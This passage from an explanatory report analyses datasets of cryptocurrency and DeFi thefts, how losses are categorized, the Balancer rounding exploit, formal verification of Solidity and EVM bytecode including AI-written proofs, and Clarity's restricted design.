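There is no official register of these thefts, so researchers build datasets from reports by security firms and news sites such as Rekt News. Zhou and colleagues warn that none of their three sources explains how it selects incidents, so their survey may be biased in ways they can't measure.

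Totals disagree mostly because they count different kinds of losses. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) puts the losses for 2025 at $2.51 billion. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks common software flaws, based its latest ranking on 122 incidents from the same year with losses of about $905 million, according to the audit firm Zealynx. Most of the difference comes from the theft of about $1.43 billion from Bybit, a conventional exchange, in February 2025, which OWASP left out because it counted only contract failures.

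The value of a theft can also be uncertain. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that researchers first estimated Chainflip's November 2026 loss at around $4.9 million, and the company later put it at $12 million. When attackers create new tokens, the face value means little. White reports that the Fusionist attacker created quadrillions of tokens, but selling them brought in only about $1 million on that chain and crashed the price. Totals usually count the amount taken, even if the attacker later returns it.

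Finally, the statistics depend on how researchers assign causes. Zhou and colleagues allowed several causes per incident. They attributed 42% of their 181 incidents to coding mistakes, 40% to flaws in a service's design and 30% to outside factors such as stolen keys, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Other researchers choose one cause for each incident, which makes the shares total 100% but hides the overlap.

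### The Audit Gap study

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) gives the most detailed recent breakdown. Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, started with 242 Rekt News entries from January 2022 to 27 March 2026, then removed rug pulls, in which a project's own developers take the money, and entries without a plausible loss figure. The remaining 218 incidents had total losses of $7.76 billion. For comparison, Beyer collected 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 audit firms.

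| Cause | Incidents | Losses, $ million | Share of losses | Share of audit findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | 1,894 | 24.4% | Negligible |
| Phishing and social engineering | 12 | 1,511 | 19.5% | Negligible |
| Access control | 30 | 994 | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| Price manipulation | 43 | 666 | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| Bridge exploits | 4 | 593 | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Forged or reused signatures | 2 | 516 | 6.6% | 3.3% |
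| Business logic | 37 | 298 | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| Integer overflow and arithmetic | 7 | 288 | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Flash loans | 5 | 266 | 3.4% | Not listed |
| Reentrancy | 14 | 256 | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Tampering with a supplier's software or services | 7 | 243 | 3.1% | Negligible |
| Attacks on voting | 5 | 206 | 2.7% | Not listed |
| Other | 7 | 33 | 0.4% | |

Beyer concludes that the problems auditors report differ from those that cost the most money. An audit covers one version of a contract's source code, so it can't reveal that an employee will later hand over a password. Beyer groups stolen keys, phishing, supplier tampering and voting attacks as "human-vector" attacks, which account for 49.6% of the losses.

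Part of the mismatch comes from comparing numbers of findings with amounts of money. Business logic makes up 14.6% of audit findings and only 3.8% of losses, but it accounts for 37 of the 218 incidents, or 17%, which is close to its share of findings. Price manipulation is still underrepresented in audits, with 4.3% of findings and 20% of incidents. Even a large mismatch would not show that audits fail, because developers usually fix the flaws auditors report, and fixed flaws don't lead to incidents.

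### Eight thefts and their labels

Eight thefts account for 50.6% of all the losses:

| Victim | Loss, $ million | How the attackers got in |
|---|---|---|
| Bybit | 1,430 | Deceived the people who approve transfers |
| Ronin | 624 | Stole validators' keys |
| BNB Chain's bridge | 586 | Forged a proof that faulty code accepted |
| Wormhole | 326 | Got past a faulty signature check |
| DMM Bitcoin | 304 | Stole private keys |
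| WazirX | 235 | Compromised the approval process |
| Cetus | 223 | Exploited an arithmetic overflow |
| Mixin | 200 | Stole database credentials |

Faulty code caused three of the eight, with losses of $1.14 billion. The other five lost $2.79 billion. At Bybit, the signers thought they were approving a routine transaction, but it replaced the code of the contract that held the exchange's reserves. Bybit accounts for nearly all the phishing losses. The other 11 phishing incidents cost $81 million in total, so without Bybit, phishing would fall from second place to near the bottom of the list.

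With so few large thefts, relabeling one can change the result. Beyer describes Ronin as a theft of validator keys, yet the human-vector losses for 2022 total only $502 million, less than Ronin lost. Ronin must be in another category, almost certainly access control. Moving it to stolen keys would raise the human-vector share from 49.6% to 57.6% and cut access control from 12.8% to 4.8%. Balancer, which lost over $120 million to a rounding error, presents a similar problem. Without Cetus, the arithmetic category totals only $65 million, so Balancer must be in another category or missing from the dataset.

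Beyer also finds that human-vector attacks accounted for 17% of losses in 2022, 66% in 2023, 75% in 2024 and 71% in 2025. Counting the Ronin theft as a human-vector attack raises the 2022 share to 39%, and excluding the Bybit theft lowers the 2025 share to about 25%. The high shares in 2023 and 2024 don't depend on either theft, but two years are too few to establish a trend.

### A flash loan is a means

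Some categories describe how an attacker paid for an attack, while others describe the flaw that made it possible. A flash loan supplies money, but a borrower with no flaw to exploit can only pay it back. Zhou and colleagues therefore list flash loans among an attacker's capabilities. Beyer treats them as a cause. So does *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attack detection that lists flash loans and oracle manipulation as separate types of attack, although the second bZx attack would fit both.

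Beyer counts the $197 million lost in the attack on Euler as a flash-loan loss. *Root Causes of $1 Billion Loss in Smart Contract Real-World Attacks* (Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the loss to the design of Euler's liquidation rules, combined with a function that lacked a safeguard. In April 2022 an attacker took $181 million from the DeFi project Beanstalk by using a flash loan to borrow enough votes to approve their own proposal. Beyer counts this as a voting attack rather than a flash-loan attack, and therefore as human-vector, although the attacker did not have to deceive anyone or steal a key.

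OWASP (2026) ranks flash loans fourth but describes them as a way to magnify small bugs into large losses. Cyber Security News gives the previous year's order:

| Rank | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access control | Access control |
| 2 | Business logic | Price oracle manipulation |
| 3 | Price oracle manipulation | Logic errors |
| 4 | Attacks using flash loans | Missing input validation |
| 5 | Missing input validation | Reentrancy |
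| 6 | Unchecked external calls | Unchecked external calls |
| 7 | Arithmetic errors | Flash loans |
| 8 | Reentrancy | Integer overflow and underflow |
| 9 | Integer overflow and underflow | Insecure randomness |
| 10 | Proxies and upgrades | Denial of service |

For its 2026 list, OWASP used incidents from 2025 and a survey of practitioners to forecast which risks would matter most in the following year, so the ranks can't be converted into shares of losses.

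### Where the studies agree

Rezaei and colleagues studied 50 of the most damaging attacks between 2022 and early 2025, which caused $1.09 billion in total losses. They excluded incidents that involved only stolen keys or human error. They attribute only 28% of the attacks to ordinary coding weaknesses, and 24% each to bad economic design or logic, failures in managing and upgrading a service, and outside dependencies.

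Zhou and colleagues' survey covers an earlier period, but some of its proportions are close to Beyer's:

| Share of incidents | Zhou and colleagues | Beyer |
|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | 15% | 20% |
| Stolen keys | 12% | 21% |
| Reentrancy | 7% | 6% |

The increase in stolen keys may be due to a difference in scope, because Beyer includes 24 incidents at conventional exchanges, while Zhou and colleagues studied only DeFi. Price manipulation is the most common specific type of attack in their survey, with 28 price oracle incidents, but a catch-all category for missing logic or checks has 44.

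Beyer and OWASP both rank flaws in access control, logic and pricing above reentrancy, the flaw that made smart contract exploits famous. Zhou and colleagues' survey also ranks logic and pricing flaws above reentrancy, but not access control flaws. The studies are not independent, because Beyer, Rezaei and Zhou all used Rekt News, and OWASP shares other sources with Rezaei and Zhou.

Zhou and colleagues also found that 103 of the attacks, or 56%, were not atomic, meaning that the attacker put the attacking contract on the chain in one transaction and used it in a later one. This is compatible with CyberChainBench, where nearly every attack fit into one transaction, because the theft itself could still happen in a single transaction. The gap gives defenders time to read the attacker's code and intervene, but it averaged only about an hour when the flaw was purely one of design. Of 87 services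 that could pause their contracts, 51 did so within 48 hours of the start of the attack, and only one within the first hour. Zhou and colleagues suggest that attackers had no reason to hurry because no defensive tool could analyze their contracts in time. Better tools could therefore help defenders use the gap, but could also lead attackers to shorten it.

### Losses in 2026

Beyer's 2026 data cover 15 incidents with losses of $130 million and end three weeks before the Kelp DAO theft. April's losses were at least $292 million from that theft alone.

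On 29 October thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance said a compromised developer laptop was probably to blame (Roberts, *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*, 2026). About $3 billion of the money was soon frozen (Slashdot, *Binance Suffers Biggest Crypto Hack In History With $6.3 Billion Affected*, 2026), so the final loss may be much smaller.

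In November the security firm PeckShield counted 64 hacks with losses of $268.8 million, down from $6.48 billion in October. About half of the November total came from one French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that another security firm, CertiK, put the total at $268.2 million, with $207.6 million (77%) from 11 wallet breaches. iFynx's *Crypto Hacks in November 2026* (2026), published earlier the same day, gives CertiK's total as $265.8 million.

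The change in losses since 2025 depends on whether the largest thefts are counted. Francis puts losses for the year at $8.74 billion by early November, about three and a half times the total for 2025. Without the Binance theft, the year's largest, the figure is $2.44 billion, slightly less than in 2025. If Bybit, the largest theft of 2025, is also excluded, losses more than doubled, from $1.08 billion to $2.44 billion.

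### How much of this was gamed code

Beyer's categories can be used to estimate roughly how much money attackers took by gaming code. Under a narrow definition, gaming means exploiting a bad rule that the code carried out correctly, as in the second bZx attack. This definition covers price manipulation, business logic flaws and flash loan attacks, as well as Beanstalk's vote. A broad definition includes any use of an input that the code accepted but its designers did not intend, which adds implementation bugs such as The DAO's. Both definitions exclude Ronin because the attackers had stolen the keys.

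| Category | Narrow, $ million | Broad, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | 666 | 666 |
| Business logic | 298 | 298 |
| Flash loans | 266 | 266 |
| Beanstalk's vote | 181 | 181 |
| Access control, without Ronin | | 370 |
| Bridge exploits | | 593 |
| Forged or reused signatures | | 516 |
| Integer overflow and arithmetic | | 288 |
| Reentrancy | | 256 |
| Total | 1,411 | 3,434 |
| Share of $7,764 million | 18% | 44% |

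The categories don't match the definitions exactly. Some "business logic" cases are probably plain bugs, and some access-control cases may involve stolen credentials. Counting only price manipulation and business logic would lower the narrow share to 12%.

The shares are much higher when measured by number of incidents. The narrow definition covers 86 of 218 incidents (39%), and the broad one covers 142 (65%). Gaming code is the more common kind of attack, but the largest thefts mostly happened in other ways. The number of incidents is more useful to someone designing reward code, because the size of a loss depends heavily on how much money the contract happened to hold.

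### Heavy tails and missing denominators

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme values can dominate the total. The average loss in Beyer's data is $35.6 million, and adding Binance as a 219th incident raises it to $64.2 million. Median losses are far lower than averages, at $6.5 million versus $126 million for phishing and $3.5 million versus $148 million for bridge exploits.

The estimates of gamed code are just as sensitive to a single theft:

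| Data | Narrow share of losses | Broad share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer's incidents without Bybit | 22% | 54% |
| All of Beyer's incidents | 18% | 44% |
| All of Beyer's incidents plus Binance | 10% | 24% |

(The last row leaves out every other theft after March 2026.) These shares don't show that contracts are becoming safer, or that key theft will remain the more expensive problem. One large contract failure could reverse the order. Past losses are also a poor guide to how bad the worst case could be. Bybit's was the largest theft until October 2026, and the theft that broke its record was more than four times as large.

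A loss total also needs a denominator, such as the money at risk or the number of contracts that could have failed. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Reach $8.7B in 2026, Outpacing Revenue* (2026) reports that the investment firm ARK compared losses of $8.7 billion in 2026 with a projected $5.6 billion of onchain revenue. This comparison shows how large the losses are relative to the industry's income, but not how likely a depositor is to lose money. The losses also include those of Binance, a company whose income is not protocol revenue.

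Zhou and colleagues compared losses with deposits. Bridges and yield farming services, which move deposits around in search of rewards, held 30% of the money in their comparison and suffered 44% of the losses. Decentralized exchanges held 41% of the money and suffered 12% of the losses. The deposit figures come from a single day in August 2022, after the attacks, so they are only a rough guide to what was at risk.

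Audits show how misleading a missing denominator can be. In Beyer's data, 48% of the incidents hit projects that had published at least one audit, which might suggest that audits are useless. Zhou and colleagues' figures look similar at first, since 23 of 56 attacked services, or 41%, had been through an audit. But they also counted the services that nobody had attacked:

| | Services | Attacked | Share attacked |
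|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 563 | 23 | 4.1% |
| Not audited | 213 | 33 | 15.5% |

Audited services were about a quarter as likely to suffer an attack as unaudited ones. Audits may not explain the whole difference, because teams that pay for one may be more careful in other ways. Zhou and colleagues also took their audit records from June 2022, after the last attack in the data, so services that survived until then had more time to get an audit than those an attack had already destroyed.

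## Formal verification of Solidity contracts

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program satisfies a written specification for every possible input, whereas a tester can try only some inputs and an auditor can miss a flaw. Smart contracts are better suited to formal verification than most software because they are short, their code can't change after deployment, and one mistake can cost millions of dollars.

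### From a contract to a formula

Consider a token contract that stores each account's balance and the total supply. Its designers want the balances never to add up to more than the supply, because then people would own tokens that don't officially exist. If b(a) is the balance of account a and S is the supply, the specification is one line:

Σ b(a) ≤ S.

Suppose the function that transfers v tokens works like this:

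1. Read the sender's balance and the recipient's balance, and revert if the sender has less than v.
2. Set the sender's balance to the sender's old balance minus v.
3. Set the recipient's balance to the recipient's old balance plus v.

A verification tool translates these steps into equations that relate the balances before the call, b, to the balances afterwards, b′. It then combines the equations with the specification into the question of whether there are any accounts, balances and amounts for which Σ b(a) ≤ S before the call, the call succeeds, and Σ b′(a) > S afterwards.

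A program called a solver looks for an answer using algebra and logic instead of trying values one at a time. Here it finds one in which the sender and recipient are the same account. If that account holds 10 tokens, the supply is 10 and v is 5, step 2 sets the balance to 5 and step 3 sets it to 15. Anyone could create tokens by paying themselves. A tester who only tried transfers between two different people would have missed this.

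Reading the recipient's balance after step 2 fixes the error. Every successful transfer then subtracts v from the sum and adds v back, so the solver reports that no violating state exists. The tool can track the sum as one extra variable and adjust it whenever the code writes a balance, so it doesn't need to add up every possible account.

The tool also checks that the invariant holds at deployment and that every other public function preserves it. If all the checks pass, the invariant holds after any number of transactions, in any order.

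A true property can still fail this check. Suppose the designers had specified that no single balance exceeds the supply. The corrected contract satisfies that too, but the solver could start from a state where two accounts hold 10 tokens each and the supply is 10. Neither balance exceeds the supply, but a transfer of 5 tokens from one account to the other leaves a balance of 15, which does. The contract cannot reach that starting state, because the balances add up to 20. The user has to recognize the alarm as false and supply a stronger invariant that excludes the state, such as the one about the sum.

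### SolCMC, the Certora Prover and KEVM

SolCMC comes with the Solidity compiler. Programmers write properties into the contract as assertions, and SolCMC looks for a series of transactions that violates one. The Certora Prover uses a separate specification language that can express more kinds of property. The Prover may start from states that the contract can't reach, as in the example above, so its users have to rule those states out.

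*LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu, 2025) tested both tools on 667 tasks. Each task paired a property with a version of one of five contracts, and many of the versions contained deliberate errors.

| Result | SolCMC | Certora Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the tool could express | 254 | 494 |
| Correct answers | 167 | 375 |
| False alarms about true properties | 25 | 56 |
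| False properties reported as true | 14 | 58 |
| No answer | 48 | 5 |

The Certora Prover failed to give an answer only five times, when it timed out on the largest contract, a lender of about 300 lines. SolCMC could express almost none of the lender's properties, and it usually failed to produce transactions demonstrating the violations it reported.

False approvals are more dangerous than false alarms, and the Certora Prover approved about a quarter of the false properties for which it returned a verdict. Both tools use simplified models of how contracts behave, for example by ignoring gas, and some simplifications hide real violations. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the tasks deliberately included obscure features of Solidity and the researchers wrote the specifications themselves.

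*Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) describes one of these errors in a bank contract of about 20 lines. The property is that a withdrawal leaves every other customer's balance unchanged. It is false, though it looks obviously true because the function changes only the caller's balance. Through reentrancy, the caller can have another contract make a deposit before the withdrawal ends. The Certora Prover reported the property as true. With SolCMC, one solver returned "unknown" and the other correctly returned "false" but gave no counterexample.

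Neither tool can express some properties that depend on several transactions, such as a guarantee that customers can always eventually withdraw their money. *KindHML* (Bartoletti, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can check such guarantees, but only for contracts written in a reduced version of Solidity.

A third method works on bytecode, the compiled instructions that the network runs. KEVM is a complete mathematical description of the Ethereum Virtual Machine. *A Formal Verification Tool for Ethereum VM Bytecode* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents a verifier built from KEVM, and the verifier's proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct.

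That independence would have mattered at the exchange Curve, where attackers drained several pools in July 2023. The pools' source code gave every function that moved deposits the same lock against reentrancy. Faulty versions of the compiler for Vyper, another contract language, created a separate lock for each function, so an attacker in the middle of withdrawing could still call the deposit function. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, points out that a proof about the source code would have shown the lock to be correct if the proof assumed a correct compiler. Baek reproduced the flaw on the deployed bytecode and proved that the lock works in a later version built with a corrected compiler.

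### The deposit contract

Anyone who wants to become an Ethereum validator must send ether to the deposit contract. The contract records deposits in a tree of hashes, like those some bridges use to check events on other chains. The tree has room for about 4.3 billion deposits, which makes it too large to recalculate in full each time, so the contract stores a few dozen hashes and uses them to update the top of the tree.

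The Ethereum Foundation paid for a proof that this shortcut is correct. In *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract*, Park, Zhang and Rosu first proved that the shortcut gives the same result as rebuilding the whole tree, then used KEVM to prove that the bytecode implements it. The work took engineers with doctorates in formal methods seven person-weeks for about 100 lines of source code.

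They found a bug in the algorithm because they could not complete the proof. At each level of the tree, the code uses one binary digit of the number of deposits to choose how to combine the hashes. In a tree with two levels and room for four deposits, it uses the last two digits. The number 4 is 100 in binary, so its last two digits match those of 0, and the code reports a full tree as empty. Nobody could have filled the real tree, since each deposit requires at least 1 ETH and fewer than 130 million ETH existed. The developers still fixed the bug by never filling the last place.

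Another bug came from the compiler, which had hard-coded the amount of gas for one operation. If a future version of Ethereum had required more gas for that operation, every deposit would have failed. Park and colleagues found this bug late, when they reviewed the specification with the contract's developers. Until then, the specification had covered only the gas requirements in force at the time.

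Parts of the algorithm's proof were on paper until *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (Cassez, 2021) provided a version that a computer could check. The 2020 proof and the bugs concerned a Vyper version of the contract, but the live contract was written in Solidity. Baek has since proved that the live contract's bytecode keeps a count and tree that exactly match the deposits people made. The proof starts from a simulated new deployment, and Baek has not yet checked the live contract's stored data against it. By October 2026, people had made 2,565,727 deposits through the contract.

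This contract was unusually well suited to a proof. Its correct output is defined exactly as the result of rebuilding the tree from scratch. It also only takes money in, so an attacker can't make it pay out. An exchange is harder to verify because it has to pay strangers, and its designers have no simple reference calculation for which trades are fair.

### How Balancer lost $128 million

On 3 November 2025 an attacker took $128.64 million from the exchange Balancer in less than 30 minutes, according to *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025). Balancer had commissioned several audits and a formal verification of the pools involved.

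These pools held tokens with closely related values, such as ether and tokens that represent staked ether. Depositors received pool shares, which were also tokens that people could trade in the same pool. Since one staked-ether token might be worth 1.05 ether, the contract multiplied amounts by a conversion rate before applying its pricing formula. Solidity has no fractions, so the contract had to round the result, and it always rounded down.

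Rounding down is safe for an amount the pool receives, because the trader gets slightly less credit. But when a trader asks for an exact amount from the pool, rounding that amount down makes the pool charge too little, because it calculates the payment for less than it gives out.

In a code comment quoted in Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the programmers acknowledged that the right rounding direction depended on which way the tokens were moving, but added that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". It was minimal for normal trades, but not for very small ones. At a rate of 1.05, a request for 17 of a token's smallest units should count as 17.85 units, but the contract counts 17, an error of 4.8%. On a request for 1,000,017 units, the contract loses the same 0.85 of a unit, which is less than a ten-thousandth of one percent. A whole token has 10¹⁸ units,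 so the error would normally be worth far less than the gas fee.

The attacker increased the rounding error by shrinking the pool. Balancer let users run a batch of trades and settle at the end, so the attacker could sell pool shares they did not yet have. They exchanged these for nearly all the pool's real tokens, which brought one token's balance down to 8 or 9 units. Barda and colleagues report that at that size, rounding could cause an error of up to 10% in a single operation. The attacker then made dozens of small trades that lowered the value of each share, bought back the shares they owed at the lower price, and kept the difference.

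A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why this was so profitable:

| Event | Tokens in pool | Shares outstanding | Tokens per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Attacker sells 990 borrowed shares for 990 tokens | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Small trades take 5 tokens through rounding errors | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Attacker buys 990 shares for 495 tokens and settles the debt | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

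The attacker ends up with 500 tokens, only 5 of them from the rounding errors. The other 495 come from halving the share price while the pool is nearly empty, then buying back the shares at that price. The depositors lose half the value of the full pool.

In the real attack, a single atomic transaction took about $63 million from two pools while the attacker's contract was still being set up.

Auditors had come close to finding the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* recounts that the firm reported the same rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021. The firm could not tell whether anyone could exploit it there, so it listed the severity as undetermined. In September 2022, the firm reviewed the pools that were later attacked, but the library containing the pricing formula was out of scope.

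Certora also examined the pools in 2022 and proved two main properties:

- The users' share balances never add up to more than the total supply of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without increasing the pool's assets.

The rule about share balances is the same invariant as in the token example. Both properties hold at every step of the table above. The attacker never creates shares from nothing, and when they buy 990 shares, the pool's assets increase by 495 tokens. The proofs were correct, but neither property specified how much a new share should cost.

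Certora names two other properties that would have revealed the flaw:

- **Round trip:** swapping one token for another and back never leaves a trader with more than they started with.
- **Share value:** no user's action reduces the value of a pool share.

In the table, the share value falls from 1 to 0.5, and the attacker profits by selling shares and buying them back. A solver checks every possible balance, including 8 units, so nobody would have had to think of shrinking the pool.

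Certora identified these properties in hindsight, and writing them down in 2022 might not have been enough. Its engineers had replaced the pricing formula with a simpler one to make the proofs manageable, and Certora now says this can hide small rounding errors. Balancer's next version was still too complex for a full proof, so Certora proved the round-trip property for a simplified pool and added ordinary tests. If the simplification removes the rounding, a proof can succeed even though the real contract violates the property.

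### Attacks outside the list

A proof rules out only violations of the properties it covers. In Qin and colleagues' optimization model, each proved property adds a constraint, and the attacker can still search everything the constraints allow. Balancer's attacker found a profitable sequence that satisfied both properties Certora had proved.

Specification writers can reply that they don't have to predict attacks. They can state an outcome that should never occur, such as a profit from a round trip, and have the solver search for ways to produce it, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

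*WIP* (Bernardi, Dor and colleagues, 2020), a paper mostly by Certora staff, gives an example from a test version of the lending system Maker. In one of its auctions, bidders paid a fixed price and competed by accepting ever smaller prizes of newly created tokens. The opening prize was 2²⁵⁶ − 1 tokens, the largest number the contract could store, on the assumption that bidders would quickly bring it down. A lone bidder could ask for 2²⁵⁶ − 100 tokens, wait an hour and collect them. The Certora Prover found this problem by checking whether the token supply stayed below a limit, a property that is not specific to auctions. Auditors and bug hunters had found the same problem independently.

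A general rule like this property can also flag harmless behavior. Bernardi and colleagues checked it on 24 tokens, and 8 failed, but someone still had to decide whether each failure mattered. Six of the eight relied on a limit that people enforced outside the blockchain, and in the other two the limit depended on another contract.

General properties also protect only the people they cover. Baek proved a form of the share-value property for the bytecode behind all 524,109 trading pairs on the second version of Uniswap. If a pool has reserves x and y and T shares outstanding, then √(xy) / T never falls, except when Uniswap collects its own fee. The proof covers any sequence of calls, provided the tokens report their balances normally. This is a strong guarantee for the pool's depositors, but such a guarantee would not have prevented the second bZx attack, where the loss fell on the lender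 that relied on the pool's price.

The lender would need its own property, for example that no loan exceeds the value of its collateral, and someone would have to define value. If value means the price in the pool, bZx's contract satisfied the property during the attack. An even more general rule, that nobody can take out more than they put in, would be false of any working exchange, because traders legitimately profit by correcting prices. So the reply works best where a gain is always illegitimate, as with a round trip through a single pool, and less well where designers have to separate legitimate gains from illegitimate ones.

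### What the tools would have stopped

Tools that look only for known kinds of flaw don't need a specification. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2023), Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five such tools on the contracts from 127 real attacks, which caused losses of $2.3 billion.

Only 32 of the attacks involved a type of flaw that at least one tool was designed to find, and the tools found 11 of those. Stopping those 11 would have saved $149 million, or about 6% of the losses. All 11 used reentrancy. One tool, Slither, found all of them, and three of the five tools found none. Slither also produced many warnings about things nobody had exploited, which take time to check.

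Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools that check code against written properties could have stopped 47 of the attacks (37%), which caused $1.1 billion in losses. They counted the attacks caused by missing checks or faulty logic and assumed that a suitable property could have exposed them, without running any such tools. By that standard, the Balancer attack would count as preventable, even though Balancer's developers used formal verification. The 37% is therefore closer to an upper limit for these kinds of flaw than to a prediction.

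The paper's combined figure for both kinds of tool, 75 attacks or 59%, needs more caution because the 11 detected attacks and the 47 add up to at most 58. The 75 must therefore include attacks that the automatic tools were designed to detect but missed.

In a survey for the same paper, 59% of developers and 48% of auditors used at least one tool that could find logic errors. About three-quarters of the auditors spent at most a fifth of their time on security tools of any kind. Only 49 people took part, but they worked on or audited some of the largest DeFi projects, where one would expect tools to be most common.

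### Specifications and proofs written by AI

AI models have greatly reduced the work of verification since 2025. In the comparison of 667 tasks, Bartoletti and colleagues also asked GPT-5 whether each contract satisfied a property stated in plain English. It answered 92% correctly, but it approved 32 false properties, about 9% of the false ones. Unlike a proof, its answers came with no guarantee, so a user could not tell which approvals were wrong.

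GPT-5 was also useful for checking published proofs. Bartoletti and colleagues gave it the properties from two of Certora's published reports. In 12 cases, its answers differed from Certora's because the formal specification did not match its English description, for example by including an extra assumption. In another 6, they differed because Certora had checked a modified contract with one type of call disabled, a change the report did not mention. A reader who relied on the English text would have believed that Certora had proved more than it had.

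A model's answer that a property is false is easier to check than an answer that it is true. In Bartoletti and Lipparini's Neuroforger, the user writes the violation as a test with blanks for the attacker's contracts, transactions and amounts. GPT-5 fills in the blanks, and the tool runs the test. A passing test proves the violation, however GPT-5 found it. If GPT-5 finds no violation, the tool returns "true?" rather than "true", because a better search might still find one.

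Agents can now also write complete proofs that a computer checks. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, had them prove that the bytecode of 35 real contracts matches a readable specification. The agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose checker rejects any invalid step. For the nine contracts measured in detail, each proof took between 6 and 35 hours. An agent running GPT-6 Astra verified the contract behind Uniswap's third version in about 30 hours from a single prompt. The evaluation was completed within one month using two subscriptions that cost $200 a month each. After a small change to one contract's source code, an agent repaired the proof in less than two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original.

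Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou also proved that a standard token's balances always add up to the total supply. They proved this for the specification, then used the match between the specification and the bytecode to extend the result to the bytecode. This lets people study a page of readable rules instead of thousands of machine instructions.

A proof that bytecode matches its specification does not show that the specification is safe. In this system, a script drafts the specification from the contract's source code, and an agent corrects it wherever it doesn't match the bytecode. The specification therefore describes what the contract does, including its mistakes. A specification drafted this way from Balancer's code would have included the line that rounded down, and the proof would have succeeded. Someone would still have had to check separately whether a trader could profit from a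 round trip.

Baek reached a similar conclusion after directing agents that wrote proofs about eight deployed contracts, including the deposit contract and Uniswap's. The work took 15 days, 60 to 75 hours of Baek's time and about $235 in subscriptions, though it built on months of earlier work. Making sure that each proved statement meant what its English description said, and was worth proving, had become harder than writing the proofs. For example, an earlier version of the Uniswap statements allowed a withdrawal to be matched with the wrong token balances. Baek corrected it but found no satisfactory way to rule out other mistakes like it.

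## Contract languages restricted to make analysis easier

Verification tools for Solidity must handle any program written in it. Some blockchains use languages that leave out the features that make programs hard to analyze. People often describe three of these languages, Clarity, Scilla and Michelson, as decidable.

### Halting and gas

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability* outlines a proof by the computer scientist Christopher Strachey. Suppose a program H could always tell. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P itself, then runs forever if H predicts that P will stop, and stops otherwise. H would be wrong about P either way, so H cannot exist.

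The same limit applies to questions about money, such as whether a contract ever pays out. For any program, someone can write a contract that runs the program and then pays the caller. The contract pays only if the program stops, so an algorithm that could always determine whether a contract ever pays could also determine whether any program stops. No algorithm can do this in general, but people can still prove properties of particular contracts, as they did for Ethereum's deposit contract.

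Gas limits and finite storage make every question about a contract's behavior decidable in principle, but checking every case would take far too long. Each call stops when it finishes or uses up its gas, so a computer could try every call from every possible state. However, a function that takes two ordinary Ethereum integers has 2⁵¹² possible inputs, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Trying a billion per second would take more than 10¹³⁷ years.

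A payout that needs more gas than a block allows can never go through. Stacks gives the example of GovernMental, a game on Ethereum that had to clear its list of players before paying the winner. The list grew so long that clearing it exceeded the block's gas limit. Developers need to know in advance how much gas a call could use, which is hard to work out when a language allows open-ended loops.

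### Clarity

Clarity is the contract language of Stacks, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin. Its specification, *The Clarity Smart Contract Language* (Blankstein and Galabru, 2018), bans recursion and allows loops only over lists, each of which has a maximum length. A contract can call another contract and use the result, but the calls may not form a cycle, which rules out reentrancy. A contract can name another in its code only if the other already exists, so these calls always go to older contracts.

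These rules make it possible to calculate the maximum cost of a call from the length of its inputs. If a list has at most 100 entries and handling each one costs at most 50 units, looping over the list costs at most 5,000 units.

Blankstein and Galabru's example is a faucet, a contract that gives a small amount of currency to each account once. Here is a version for early releases of Clarity:

```
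(define-map claimed principal bool)

(define-public (claim)
  (let ((user tx-sender))
    (asserts! (map-insert claimed user true) (err u1))
    (as-contract (stx-transfer? u1 tx-sender user))))
```

The fifth line records the claim and stops if the user has claimed before. The last line makes the payment. Normally `tx-sender` is the user who sent the transaction, but inside `as-contract` it is the contract itself, which lets the contract spend its own money.

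The Clarity language makes it easy to determine whether a contract call will halt and how much computation it can use, but not how the contract will behave in general. Suppose a contract pays anyone who submits a 32-byte value with a particular SHA-256 hash. Every call halts, and the maximum computation is easy to calculate. But to find out whether the contract can ever pay, someone would have to search 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and no publicly known method is much faster than trying them. Stacks' documentation page *Clarity* therefore goes too far when it says that decidability lets people know with certainty what a program will do.

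The network runs Clarity's source code directly, so a compiler cannot introduce an error like the one at Curve. The software that runs the code can still have faults. *Clarity 5 (and epoch 3.4)* is a proposal to correct several of them, including a signature check that hashed its input twice. In the forum thread *Suspected Bug*, a developer describes contracts that passed every check at deployment and then failed when someone used them.

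### Scilla

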